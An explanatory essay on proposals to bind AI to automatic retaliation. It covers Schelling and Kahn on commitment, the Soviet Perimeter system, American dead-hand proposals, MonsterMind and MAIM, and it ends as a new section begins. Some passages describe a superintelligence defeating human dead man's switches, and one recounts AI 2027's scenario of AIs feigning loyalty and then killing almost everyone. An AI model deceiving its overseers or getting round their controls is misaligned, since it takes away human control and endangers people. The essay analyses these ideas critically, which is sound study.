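# Binding a superintelligence to retaliate automatically: deterrence, accidents and control

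## What does it mean to bind an AI to retaliate, and why would anyone want to?

Deterrence means preventing an attack by giving the would-be attacker a reason to hold back. In one extreme proposal, a state would commit a very capable AI in advance to punish anyone who carries out an AI-enabled attack, and no human would decide anything when the attack came. An AI-enabled attack is a cyber, biological, military or other attack that an AI planned, carried out or made possible. In the strongest version of the proposal, the retaliating AI is a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field of thought.

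No superintelligence exists, so binding one to retaliate is still only a proposal. The reasoning behind it comes largely from American nuclear strategists of the 1950s and 1960s, who worked out why a country might want to make its own retaliation automatic and also found several reasons not to.

A retaliation system consists of the sensors, decision rule, AI and weapons (or other penalties) used to respond to an attack. Retaliation is automatic if it follows once set conditions are met, without a human decision at the time. The proposal combines automation with binding, but either can exist without the other. A system that fires by itself is automatic but hardly binding if the president can switch it off. A leader who publicly swears to retaliate has bound himself to some degree, even with no machine involved.

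Deterrence by punishment means threatening harm in return for an attack, while deterrence by denial means making the attack unlikely to succeed. Binding an AI to retaliate is a form of deterrence by punishment, and it needs a red line, which is a stated act that would trigger the punishment.

### The credibility problem

Suppose an attacker gains 5 (in arbitrary units) from attacking and keeps that gain whatever happens next, but loses 20 if the victim retaliates. If the attacker puts the chance of retaliation at *p*, it expects 5 − 20*p* from attacking and 0 from not attacking, so the threat deters it only if *p* is above 25%. Denial lowers the expected gain from the attack. If a defence halves the attack's chance of success, the expected gain falls to 2.5, and any chance of retaliation above 12.5% is enough to deter the attacker.

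Deterrence depends on the attacker's estimate of *p*, the probability that the threat will be carried out. Strategists call this estimate the threat's credibility. In this example, a victim with enormous weapons still fails to deter an attacker who puts *p* at 5%.

Deterrence can fail when the attacker considers the choice the victim would face after an attack, by which point the damage can't be undone. Suppose the victim would lose a further 10 by retaliating, because the attacker would hit back, and would recover nothing. A victim that weighs only future consequences will not retaliate. An attacker who can follow this reasoning puts *p* near zero and attacks. Before an attack, the victim wants to be a country that would retaliate, even though it would prefer not to once attacked.

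Herman Kahn, a physicist and nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, observed that a president whose anger had long enough to cool would see that revenge might make less sense than making the best of a bad situation. John Wohlstetter (2010) reprints the passage, from Kahn's book *On Thermonuclear War*, in *Herman Kahn*.

Real victims are not quite so detached. Anger and the wish to discourage the next attacker both raise *p*, and retaliation may also benefit the victim by stopping an attack that is still going on. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling thought that some threats are believable without any extra commitment. Nobody supposed, for example, that Churchill had recalculated the costs before promising to fight on the beaches. Schelling thought it was harder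 to make a believable threat to fight for someone else, or over something that might not be worth a war. The main difficulty in those cases, he thought, was persuading the enemy that one would really have to act.

A threat can be credible even when carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. Schelling noted that people cross busy streets against the lights and deter trucks by walking in front of them. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, argues against the common claim that such threats can't be credible. Deterrence depends on whether the other side believes the harm will come, and whether that harm outweighs what it hoped to gain.

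### Giving up the freedom to back down

Schelling's answer to the credibility problem was to remove the choice to back down. A commitment device is anything that makes it hard or impossible to go back on a threat or promise. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), he quoted his own early statement that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

Schelling's standard example is an army that burns the bridge behind it. While the bridge stands, the enemy keeps advancing because it expects the army to decide that retreat is in its long-run interest. Once the bridge is gone, the enemy can no longer count on that preference, because the army can only fight. Schelling described this as passing the initiative to the other side, which now has the last chance to avoid a collision and would have to make the awful decision to go ahead.

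Slantchev lists three ways of making a commitment credible: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs, and manipulating risk. Burning a bridge is an example of the first, and making a public promise that would ruin a leader who broke it is an example of the second. Automatic retaliation mainly reduces freedom of action. In *Out of the Loop*, the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2025) argue that a leader who switches on such a system makes a more believable threat than one who keeps the decision, because a computer will not take into account that using nuclear weapons would be irrational or disastrous unless somebody has programmed it to. Their survey experiments provide some support for this, though it is uneven.

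In the 25% example, the attacker's doubts about the machine matter as much as the machine's reliability. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that human leaders alone would retaliate, and a 90% chance that a working automatic system would. If it sees a 50% chance that the system is real and switched on, it estimates *p* at 50%, twice what deterrence requires. The estimate falls back to 25% only when the attacker gives the system less than a one-in-five chance of being real. On these made-up numbers, an attacker who only half believes in the machine is still deterred, which helps to explain why merely talking about automaticity has tempted governments.

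National leaders have talked about retaliating automatically. Schelling recounts a 1959 meeting at which the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks into Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically." Khrushchev's colleagues repeated "automatically" in chorus. In October 1962, at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy declared that any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any nation in the Western hemisphere would require "a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union." Schelling thought this statement fit poorly with the administration's own policy of proportioning the response to the provocation, and that it must have made all-out war after a single explosion somewhat more likely. He was unenthusiastic about Khrushchev's performance too, and wanted something "less idiosyncratic" for the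 50 billion dollars a year that the United States spent on defence.

Schelling wrote that if a country could credibly make its retaliation fully mechanical, so that it had to carry out its threat, it would not be crazy to do so. But the country would have to be sure that its adversary understood the consequences of crossing the line and would have control over itself. An automatic commitment by an AI cannot deter an attacker that doesn't know about it or doesn't understand how it works. The second condition fails if a government's own AI agents launch an attack that nobody ordered, because the government then lacks control over itself in Schelling's sense. No threat could have prevented that attack, but retaliation would still follow.

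By this logic, the penalty doesn't have to be vast. In a footnote, Schelling mentions tanks on riot duty, where the threat to fire machine guns isn't credible because it is too extreme. A mildly electrified bumper protected the tanks better because it was automatic and much less drastic.

A threat doesn't have to be certain to work, either. Schelling's other main idea about threats is the "threat that leaves something to chance", which is also the title of a chapter in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). Schwartz and Horowitz retell his illustration of two mountain climbers roped together. One wants to coerce the other but cannot plausibly promise to jump, since both would die. He can, however, step closer to the edge, where either might slip. The other climber only has to believe that this raises the odds of an accident, not that he would choose death. The earlier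 arithmetic shows why this can work: an attacker who is deterred only when *p* is above 25% will give way to a real 30% risk of disaster, even if it is sure that nobody would deliberately order the disaster.

An automatic retaliation system can exert both kinds of pressure. It removes the builder's option to back down, and because it might misfire, it also resembles a step towards the edge. The second effect is uncomfortable for the builder, who faces the same danger that frightens the adversary.

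### Kahn's doomsday machine

Kahn took the logic to its extreme to see where it failed. In an article published the same year as his book, Kahn (1960) imagined a device, costing perhaps 10 billion dollars, built to destroy the earth. It would sit thousands of feet underground, connected to a computer that took readings from thousands of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil, the computer would trigger the device. The book's wording is slightly different. In the excerpt that Air Force Magazine published as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), the device is built to destroy "all human life" and has hundreds of sensors.

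Kahn then wrote that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accident, and controllable. He judged the machine probably better than any existing or proposed alternative on the first five. It is obviously frightening. It is inexorable because an enemy could hardly destroy it before it fired, and because it operates automatically, so neither humanitarian feeling nor enemy threats could weaken the resolve to retaliate. It is persuasive because even the most simple-minded could understand what it does. It would probably be cheap compared with the military budgets of the day.

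The machine scores well on accidents only by comparison with other weapons. Kahn thought accidental or unauthorised triggering would be less likely than with complicated, dispersed forces such as missile submarines and bombers on airborne alert. The machine had few buttons and a simple design, so its makers could see where trouble might arise. But he added that the chance would still be "too high to be acceptable".

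The doomsday machine fails outright on control. "A failure will kill too many people, and kill them too automatically," Kahn wrote, with no chance for a human to intervene or make the final decision. The book also describes the machine as "not sufficiently controllable". Even under the reliable command of national leaders, without a computer making the decision, it would give a few individuals a power over the whole world that, he thought, neither NATO nor the United States would pay for. If forced to choose, most decision-makers would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack or accommodate the enemy to the point of surrender than buy one.

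He reported that almost all the military officers and senior civilians who heard the idea in two years of briefings rejected it. The exceptions were some intellectuals, especially certain scientists and engineers. He thought they had focused on making deterrence as effective as possible and forgotten the other objectives.

A variant of the machine, which Kahn called the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, comes close to the present proposal. Its computer would have whatever it needed to be "well informed" about world affairs, and the United States would publish a "Soviet Criminal Code" listing the acts for which the machine would destroy the world. Kahn expected the Soviet Union to rush out its own machine and code, and the first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side's machine. Even if only one side published a code, he thought it impossible to draw a useful and unambiguous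 line around all the lesser provocations, so the first difference of interpretation would lead the machine to destroy the world.

Such a commitment also deters only those who know of it. Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND colleague of Kahn's, recalls on the broadcaster WTTW's site that Stanley Kubrick borrowed the doomsday machine from Kahn for his 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*. In the film, the Soviet leader installs the machine before telling anyone, and a rogue American commander sets it off.

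Whether Kahn's objection to scale applies to an AI depends on the penalty. A retaliation system that froze an attacker's assets or disabled its data centres would not kill billions of people. His objection to automaticity applies in full, because the AI is meant to retaliate without a human decision. His favourable judgments are less likely to apply. He considered the machine reliable, easy to understand and relatively safe from accident because it was simple, and a superintelligence would be about as complex as a machine could be.

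### Why AI-enabled attacks strain ordinary deterrence

Nuclear deterrence has mostly involved a few governments with a lot to lose and weapons whose use would be obvious. AI-enabled attacks might differ in several ways.

Speed is the most familiar worry. Schwartz and Horowitz cite scholars who fear that automated systems will make decisions so fast that a conflict escalates before people can step in. An attack that took minutes might also cripple a victim's forces or networks before its leaders could respond, if they needed hours to confer. Other scholars they cite expect the same technology to improve early warning, which would give leaders more time to think. So the speed of attacks may be a reason to automate retaliation, or to improve warning and leave the decision to people.

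An attacker might also target the country's leaders. Albert Wohlstetter argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence depends on a country's ability to strike back with what it has left after a first attack, which strategists call second-strike capability. Surviving weapons are of little use if nobody survives to order their use. Small autonomous drones that hunted down officials, or a cyberattack that cut their communications, would lower the attacker's estimate of *p* without destroying any missiles. The Soviet Union built its semi-automatic Perimeter system because it feared this kind of attack.

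Attribution, which means working out who carried out or ordered an attack, could be harder than for a ballistic missile with a visible launch point. A computer intrusion can run through machines in many countries, and an engineered disease may at first look natural. Automation alone does not help with this. If a system always retaliates but identifies the right culprit only one time in five, it punishes someone innocent the other four times. The attacker faces only a 20% chance of punishment, which is below the 25% threshold, so they still expect to gain.

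Retaliation may also fail to deter small groups. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and intended to kill on a large scale. It tried to make weapons from botulinum toxin and anthrax and failed at both, in large part because its members did not understand the organisms they were growing. The sarin it used in its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway was impure. An AI that supplied the missing expertise would let more people cause such harm, including some who have no territory and little else to lose. In the earlier example, if everything a group values is worth 4 units, an attack that gains it 5 leaves it ahead even when retaliation is certain. A commitment device cannot deter such a group, because the device only raises *p*, which is already at its maximum.

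A simple automatic trigger helps against fast attacks and attacks on the leadership, because the weak point in both is the human decision. It does little against unidentified attackers or people with nothing to lose.

### What a superintelligence is supposed to add

The case for using a superintelligence is that it could fill some of these gaps. It might be able to tell an attack from a sensor fault, identify the attacker, and fit the penalty to the act. Kahn's computer could only count explosions or check a list. A superintelligence might also be able to find a small group and strike the few things that group cares about. It might survive an attack that killed the government, by running in many places and repairing what it lost. All of this is conjecture, since nobody has built such a machine.

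An AI with judgment might also decide not to retaliate, which a simple trigger cannot do. Schwartz and Horowitz's argument works because an ordinary computer does not weigh the consequences of retaliating. A superintelligence with any wider concern for its makers' welfare would see after an attack, as a calm president would, that retaliating gains nothing. The binding would have to hold against the AI's own reasoning, and the attacker would have to believe that it held, or the AI's threat would have the same credibility problem as the president's.

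People who can stop the AI also weaken its threat. Corrigibility is an AI's readiness to let authorised people correct it or shut it down, and most people would want a lot of it in a machine with weapons. But in Schelling's terms an off switch is an unburned bridge, a way to back out of the threat, and an attacker can hope to persuade, threaten or bribe whoever holds it. Removing the switch makes the threat more believable, but the machine then fails the requirement of control, which is why Kahn rejected his own Doomsday Machine.

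## What has been built, and what has been proposed?

As far as outsiders can tell, no state has ever handed its whole nuclear force to a system that retaliates without a human decision. The Soviet Union came closest with Perimeter, a system for launching its missiles after an American strike had killed its leaders or cut them off, which it put on combat duty in 1985. Perimeter is better known as the Dead Hand, and "a dead hand" now means any system meant to ensure retaliation in those circumstances.

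Most of the public detail about Perimeter comes from two American journalists. David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the late Cold War arms race, described the system in an interview with the political website Daily Kos (2009). Nicholas Thompson (2009) described it in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, an article for Wired. Both drew on the account of Valery Yarynich, a colonel in the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces who worked on the system shortly before it entered service. Where the two journalists agree, they may only be repeating him, although Thompson found two other Soviet insiders who confirmed that the system existed.

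### How Perimeter works

In the late 1970s Soviet leaders began to fear that an American strike would kill them before they could order a response. American policy gave them some reason to fear this. In 1980 President Carter signed a secret directive, PD-59, that targeted the Soviet political leadership, and Hoffman says Pentagon officials then leaked that part so Moscow would know. From December 1983 the United States stationed fast, accurate Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Hoffman says the Kremlin feared they could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes, while Thompson says Soviet planners expected 10 to 15 minutes between detecting an attack and being hit.

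Thompson describes the system as a series of if/then steps:

1. Perimeter normally lies semi-dormant. In a crisis, a high official switches it on.
2. It then monitors a network of seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. If the sensors pick up explosions, the system checks whether any communication link to the war room of the General Staff still works. If a link does work, and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour goes by without further signs of attack, the system shuts down. Somebody who can order a counterattack is presumably still alive.
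4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes straight to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. The people in the bunker decide whether to launch.
6. If they do, command missiles take off from hardened silos. In flight they radio launch orders to whatever Soviet weapons have survived.

Hoffman tells nearly the same story but gives the officers a checklist of three conditions: the switch is on, all communications with the Kremlin and the commanders have stopped, and there is seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. He puts three or four duty officers in a concrete globe buried near a small town outside Moscow. His book calls them "relatively junior duty officers", as quoted in The Independent's review, *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*. Thompson thinks the person on duty might be a minister sent in during the crisis, or a 25-year-old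 fresh out of military academy. Several officers would be a better safeguard than one if each could refuse.

Sources use the name "Dead Hand" for different things. In the 2009 interview Hoffman kept it for a fully automatic version that the Soviet Union planned and then dropped, while Thompson uses it for Perimeter as a whole. Vitalii Katayev, a former adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee, used it for a part of the system. According to the blogger Rijmenants (2010), Katayev told an interviewer in 1995 that the Dead Hand was one of two triggers for the command missiles, which implies that people could also fire them another way. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, released his interview and others in 2009 with *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. A claim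 that the Soviet Union built an automatic Dead Hand is therefore hard to assess without knowing which of these is meant.

### The officer in the bunker

Hoffman and Thompson agree on the main point, that a human stayed in the launch chain. Hoffman says that Soviet planners drew up designs that left out the men in the bunker, but backed off because even they thought it too risky to entrust the decision to computers. Yarynich told Thompson that before 1985 the Soviets had designed several systems that could launch a counterattack without human involvement, and that the high command rejected all of them. He said that the people in the bunker "can" launch, and he wanted the word "can" underlined.

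Perimeter automates the warning and the handover of authority, but by the definitions used here it doesn't retaliate automatically. People can stop the sequence by leaving the system off, by keeping a line open to the General Staff, or by refusing to launch from the bunker. Once the command missiles are in the air, machines carry out the rest of the sequence.

It is hard to say how much protection the officer gives. Thompson pointed out that he would be a soldier cut off underground with a checklist in front of him, and every sign would suggest that the enemy had just destroyed his country and everyone he knew. Soldiers learn to follow checklists. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do, Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button." A threat that depends on such a person is a little less certain than a fully mechanical one, but it is also less likely to end the world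 because of a faulty sensor. The Soviet high command evidently preferred this arrangement.

The United States built similar parts but never joined them. It had its own command missiles, called the Emergency Rocket Communications System, and seismic and radiation sensors that could detect nuclear explosions around the world. It relied on people to retaliate after a strike on the leadership. In an operation called Looking Glass, it kept an aircraft in the air at all times from 1961 to 1990, with a crew who could give the launch order if the command centres on the ground were destroyed. Thompson writes that the Americans feared accidents and told the Soviets all about the aircraft.

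### A deterrent that nobody announced

The Soviets kept Perimeter secret. Thompson found no evidence that top officials in the Reagan administration knew of it, and George Shultz, secretary of state for most of Reagan's presidency, said he had never heard of it. The Soviet Union's own lead arms negotiator at the time hadn't heard of it either. The system became public only in the early 1990s, when Yarynich shared details with Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer. Blair then wrote about it in The New York Times, according to Hoffman's tribute to Yarynich in West Hawaii Today (2012). Yarynich had told Hoffman that keeping such a deterrent secret was utter stupidity.

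Hoffman doesn't know why the Soviets kept quiet about Perimeter, but he suspects they worried that the Americans would find the system and target it. Thompson reports the same fear, but says there was a more important reason. According to Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, Perimeter existed largely to restrain the Soviets themselves. A leader who trusted it had less reason to launch in a hurry. If radar showed something ominous but unclear, he could switch Perimeter on and wait. If the signal turned out to be a flock of geese, the system would stand down. Explosions on Soviet soil would be much easier to confirm than distant launches.

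This is the best argument in Perimeter's favour, and it has little to do with deterrence. The argument depends on the kind of attack. Nuclear explosions shake the ground, give off radiation and raise air pressure, all within minutes, and very few other things do all three. An AI-enabled attack on a power grid, or the release of an engineered disease, might leave no such signature, so a superintelligence that waited for unmistakable evidence could wait for weeks.

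The Soviet Perimeter system is weak evidence for the proposal to bind an AI to retaliate. It shows that a state will build most of an automatic retaliation system when it fears for its leaders, but the Soviets never announced it, so it can't show that an announced system deters.

Nobody outside Russia seems to know the system's exact state today. Thompson wrote in 2009 that it was still in place, and Yarynich told him that engineers were continually upgrading it. Pavel Podvig, an American-based expert on Russian forces, called it by then "just another cog in the machine". In *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009), ABC News said only that it might still exist. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces in the 1990s, was better placed to know. In an interview that two American writers cited in 2019, he said that Perimeter was working and that Russia had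 improved it. His statement is unverified, and a retired Russian general has an obvious interest in making it.

### An American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), the two writers who cited Yesin, wanted the United States to consider a dead hand of its own. They argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, published on the national security website War on the Rocks, that a president would have less and less time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might leave only six minutes. They feared that the system for detecting an attack and passing on the president's orders, which dates largely from the Cold War, would be too slow.

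Lowther and McGiffin's remedy was for the president to decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. An AI would then detect an attack, pick the appropriate response from the approved options, and direct the forces to carry it out. They said this would go well beyond Perimeter, because the system would determine the response from its own assessment of the incoming threat.

They were more hesitant than their title suggests. They listed three other options, each of which they thought had serious drawbacks: forces that could survive a surprise attack and answer later, better intelligence combined with a readiness to strike first, and weapons stationed close enough to rivals to cut the rivals' decision time as well. They also conceded that a general AI able to learn might be far harder to design than a narrow one, since engineers can't train it on repeated nuclear wars the way they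 trained a program to play Go. Even a narrow AI would only partly solve the problem if the president had six minutes to decide.

Critics paid more attention to the title than to the caveats. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Field (*Strangelove redux*, 2019) summarized the idea as giving AI control over the launch button. Lowther replied in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2019) that his critics had attacked a straw man. His complaint had some merit for the other options, but Field's summary of the AI option was reasonable, because an AI that detects an attack, selects the response and directs the forces is not very far from one that controls the button.

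The weapons analyst Luke O'Brien gave the fullest reply in *Whither Skynet?* (2019), where he disputed the threat before addressing the remedy. He argued that Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary missile but slower over a long path, so leaders would have more warning. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, the Poseidon, can threaten coastal cities but could not reach a command base in inland Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off Washington are a real danger, but they have been one for decades. Some American submarines are always at sea, where a surprise attack on the capital would not destroy them.

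O'Brien wanted AI in the intelligence system. In 1962 American analysts had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base known for storing nuclear warheads, and of the same ship unloading in Cuba. They did not connect the two until January 1963, after the missile crisis. Software that made such connections at once could be invaluable in a crisis. But he rejected letting the software decide. He wrote that a Go program always has the correct positions of the stones, but in a war the enemy feeds false data to one's sensors and then destroys them. A system cautious enough to tolerate missing and contradictory data would lose the speed that was the reason for building it.

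Lowther replied that critics expected perfection from AI but not from people, who make mistakes under stress. He also said that the limits of AI in 2019 might not hold in five or ten years, and he was largely right about that. The worry about false data has held up better. A more capable system may notice sooner that its sensors disagree, but if the enemy has corrupted or destroyed all of them, it may have no reliable data to reason from.

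Lowther and McGiffin renewed their case in 2024, again in War on the Rocks, and *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* gave a more definite design. Soon after taking office, the president would go through a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. The system would store these responses and run in one of two modes. In manual mode, it would process warning data faster and show the president the response chosen for the most similar attack. In automatic mode, it would detect incoming weapons, find the response chosen for the most similar attack and authorise it. During a crisis, the president could switch from manual to automatic and tell the adversary about the change.

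The proposal includes a safeguard against error. Several algorithms of different design would perform each function, and the system would pass data forward only if all of them agreed. If they disagreed, a human would have to step in. The United States already checks suspected missile launches in a similar way, by comparing infrared readings from satellites with long-range radar. The safeguard would make false launches less likely, but waiting for a human to resolve a disagreement could use up the minutes that automatic mode is meant to save.

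They also offered an American precedent that was in one respect more automatic than Perimeter. Early B-52 bombers carried the Special Weapons Emergency Separation System, which would detonate the plane's nuclear weapons if enemy defences had incapacitated the crew and the aircraft fell below a set altitude. The system mattered only once a crew was flying towards its target, so people had already made the larger decision to attack.

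Lowther and McGiffin say their system would not give AI the authority to decide, because the president would have decided beforehand. This is partly true, since the president would have chosen the penalties. But the system would still judge whether an attack was real and which scenario it most resembled, and a real attack might not closely resemble any of them. The system is also not bound in Schelling's sense, since a president who can switch to automatic mode can presumably switch back.

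In 2024 they wrote that they oppose using general AI for this at all. They want many narrow tools joined by fixed rules, along the lines of a model the Naval Postgraduate School developed for unmanned ships. The best-known proposal for an AI dead hand is therefore for a fairly simple machine, not a superintelligence, which makes it easier to meet some of Kahn's requirements, such as being persuasive and easy to understand.

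### MonsterMind

Automatic retaliation can also be used against cyberattacks. In August 2014 Edward Snowden, a former contractor who had leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), told the writer James Bamford about a programme called MonsterMind. *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (Schneier, 2014) reprints the key passage. The software would constantly watch for patterns of internet traffic that suggested a foreign cyberattack, and would block any attack before it entered the country. Programs had done this for decades, but MonsterMind would also "automatically fire back, with no human involvement."

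If the description is accurate, MonsterMind is closer to strictly automatic retaliation than Perimeter, because nobody in a bunker decides whether to go ahead. Snowden pointed out that it could easily hit the wrong party. In his example, someone in China makes an attack look Russian, and the United States shoots back at a Russian hospital. *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, a wire report in The Christian Science Monitor, carried his remarks and his complaint that the software would need access to nearly all private communications entering the United States from abroad.

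The evidence for the programme is thin, because all of these accounts go back to the one interview. Reporters described the programme as planned or "in the works", so it's unclear whether it ever ran, and the NSA declined to comment on specifics. Wired's own news item, *Meet MonsterMind, the NSA Bot That Could Wage Cyberwar Autonomously* (2014), acknowledged that details were scant. The coverage doesn't specify what firing back would have involved, which matters because knocking a rented server offline for an hour is a different kind of act from wrecking a hospital's network. An American agency probably considered automatic counterattacks in cyberspace, but any stronger claim would need a document or a second witness to support it.

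In the same interview, Snowden said an intelligence officer had told him that NSA hackers tried in 2012 to plant spying software in a central router at a Syrian internet provider, disabled the router by mistake, and cut the whole country off from the internet. If this second-hand account is true, skilled people working slowly on a single machine misjudged what their own attack would do. An automatic system would have to make the same judgment in seconds, about an attack on a computer it had only just identified.

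MonsterMind was also secret, so like Perimeter it can't tell us whether an announced automatic threat works.

### Four choices

Ideas for using advanced AI in deterrence are easier to compare if we ask whom each is supposed to deter, what triggers the response, what the penalty is, and who can call it off.

Similar designs can serve very different ends. Perimeter was meant to deter a state that might strike first. But a writer in War on the Rocks points out that a state could also use an automated nuclear system offensively. Russia might invade Estonia or Poland, for example, and threaten nuclear strikes if NATO intervened. The hardware could be much the same as Perimeter's, but the red line would be different, and the system would deter countries from coming to the victim's aid.

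Lowther and McGiffin's design gives fairly clear answers to all four questions. Proposals that involve a superintelligence mostly answer one or two.

### Threats aimed at the AI itself

Some contributors to online forums have proposed the reverse, in which humanity would use an automatic retaliation system to deter a superintelligence. In one version, randomly selected people would carry implanted dead man's switches. If they died in ways that are unlikely in ordinary life but likely in an AI takeover, the switches would set off nuclear bombs, electromagnetic pulse devices or anything else that causes enough havoc. In another, a few astronauts on an asteroid would watch the Earth. If its lights went out, they would launch a projectile full of "grey goo", self-replicating machines that consume everything, to stop the AI from finishing whatever it was doing.

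The case for the implants rests on a simple calculation. Let *c* be what the AI would lose by keeping people alive and content, including any plans it must abandon. Let *D* be the damage the switches would do to the AI if they worked, and *p* the chance that they would. The AI does better to spare people if *c* is less than *pD*. The proposer thinks *c* would be tiny for an AI with the resources to spread through space, so even a small *p* would be enough.

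But the AI could also disarm the switches first, at some loss *k*, and then do as it liked. The threat holds only if *c* is also less than *k*. People replying to the asteroid idea raised the same objection. One suggested that the AI could simply leave the lights on, and another that anything able to threaten every human on Earth could probably defeat the mechanism too. A plan that depends on a high *k* is awkward when the opponent is, by definition, better than people at nearly everything.

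The person who suggested the asteroid wondered whether ten separate mechanisms might be too many for the AI to defeat, and later mentioned fifty. More mechanisms would raise *k*, but as someone else pointed out in a reply, they would also raise the chance of an accident. Suppose, for illustration, that each mechanism has a 1% chance a year of going off by mistake, independently of the others. With ten mechanisms, the chance of at least one accident is just under 10% a year. With fifty, it is about 39%. The penalty in these schemes falls mainly on the people they are meant to protect. The proposer eventually agreed that the matter was more complicated than it had first seemed.

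These posts are a few paragraphs long and explicitly speculative. None explains who would build the switches, how the switches would identify a suspicious death, or why a war or a new disease wouldn't trigger them.

### An AI that enforces a treaty

A different idea is to have an AI enforce an agreement between states. In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, the leading American and Chinese AIs negotiate a deal between the two countries. They also help design Consensus-1, a new AI meant to replace the older systems on both sides and hold both countries to the deal.

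Of all these ideas, this one comes closest to binding a superintelligence, because the AI is actually superintelligent and the arrangement is useful only if neither government can change the AI's mind later. It is meant to deter the governments themselves, and the trigger is a breach of the treaty. The penalty is less clear. An AI that ran both countries' data centres might never need to punish anyone, because it could refuse to do forbidden work. That would be deterrence by denial, or a commitment to restraint, rather than retaliation.

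In the darker of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the AIs that broker the deal are only pretending to serve their governments, and they go on to kill almost everyone. *AI 2027* is a scenario, so it didn't have to specify a mechanism, but without one it shouldn't count as a design.

### Sabotage as the threat

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is often discussed alongside automatic retaliation but differs from it on nearly every point. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) described it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project if it could give the rival lasting dominance. The threatening power might begin with spying and cyberattacks, then disrupt the supply of chips, and at the extreme fire conventional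 missiles at data centres and the power plants that feed them. Because AI projects are currently easy to disrupt, the three expect such a standoff to arise more or less by itself.

Under MAIM, officials gather the intelligence, decide whether the rival has gone too far, and can stop at any stage of escalation. No AI is bound to do anything. The trigger also differs, since a rival sets off the response by trying to build a dominant AI, before it has attacked anyone. The sabotage deters mainly by denial, because a state that expects to lose its data centres has less to gain from racing.

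A more elaborate version would spread this power among many states. An international organisation would gather most of the world's advanced AI computing into a few secure facilities and could halt dangerous work by cutting off access to the machines. Each member state could also stop the work itself, by means ranging from shared off-switches to intervening alone in extreme cases. In terms of the four choices, this gives as many parties as possible the power to call a halt, whereas someone binding a superintelligence to retaliate would want to restrict that power as much as possible.

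The table sets these ideas side by side. The last row is the proposal that the others are meant to illuminate.

| System or idea | Whom it should deter | Trigger | Penalty | Who can call it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | The United States, had it known; hasty Soviet leaders | Nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and silence from the General Staff | Launch of the surviving missiles | Leaders who leave it off or stay in contact; officers in the bunker |
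| American dead hand, automatic mode | Russia, China and North Korea | Detection of an incoming nuclear strike | The president's closest stored option | The president, presumably, by returning to manual mode |
| MonsterMind, as reported | Foreign hackers, had they known | Traffic patterns that suggest an attack | Unspecified counterattack | Apparently nobody, during an attack |
| Dead man's switches against an AI | A superintelligence | Suspicious deaths, or a dark Earth | Nuclear explosions, electromagnetic pulses, grey goo | Nobody, for the implants; the astronauts, for the asteroid |
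| Treaty-enforcing AI | The governments that signed | Breach of the treaty | Unspecified | Presumably neither government alone |
| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | A state racing for dominance | The rival's AI project | Sabotage, up to missile strikes | The government making the threat |
| Superintelligence bound to retaliate | Anyone planning an AI-enabled attack | Crossing a red line | Anything from frozen assets to war | Nobody, in the strongest version |

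### The missing design

Nobody appears to have published a full design for a superintelligence bound to retaliate, so the last row of the table is based on the general idea.

A state could settle all four choices and still not know how to build the system. It would also need a way to make the AI's commitment last, a standard for how sure the AI must be that an attack happened and who ordered it, a rule for when the punishment ends, and a way to show an adversary that the commitment is real without revealing how to defeat it. Perimeter's builders had an easier version of each problem, since sensors and relays cannot judge whether to retaliate, and they still left the last step to an officer.

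The proposals get vaguer as the AI in them gets more capable. Lowther and McGiffin want a narrow system that follows stored instructions, so they can say who chooses the penalties and when. The forum posts and *AI 2027* involve superintelligences but describe hardly any of the mechanism. The most explicit suggestion for the trigger is still Kahn's "Soviet Criminal Code", which Kahn thought unworkable.

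## Would an automated threat be believed, and whom would it deter?

Perimeter and MonsterMind were both kept secret, so the best evidence on how people react to an announced automatic threat comes from three survey experiments in Britain. Schwartz and Horowitz published the final version of this work as *Delegating Destruction* (2026).

### The British experiments

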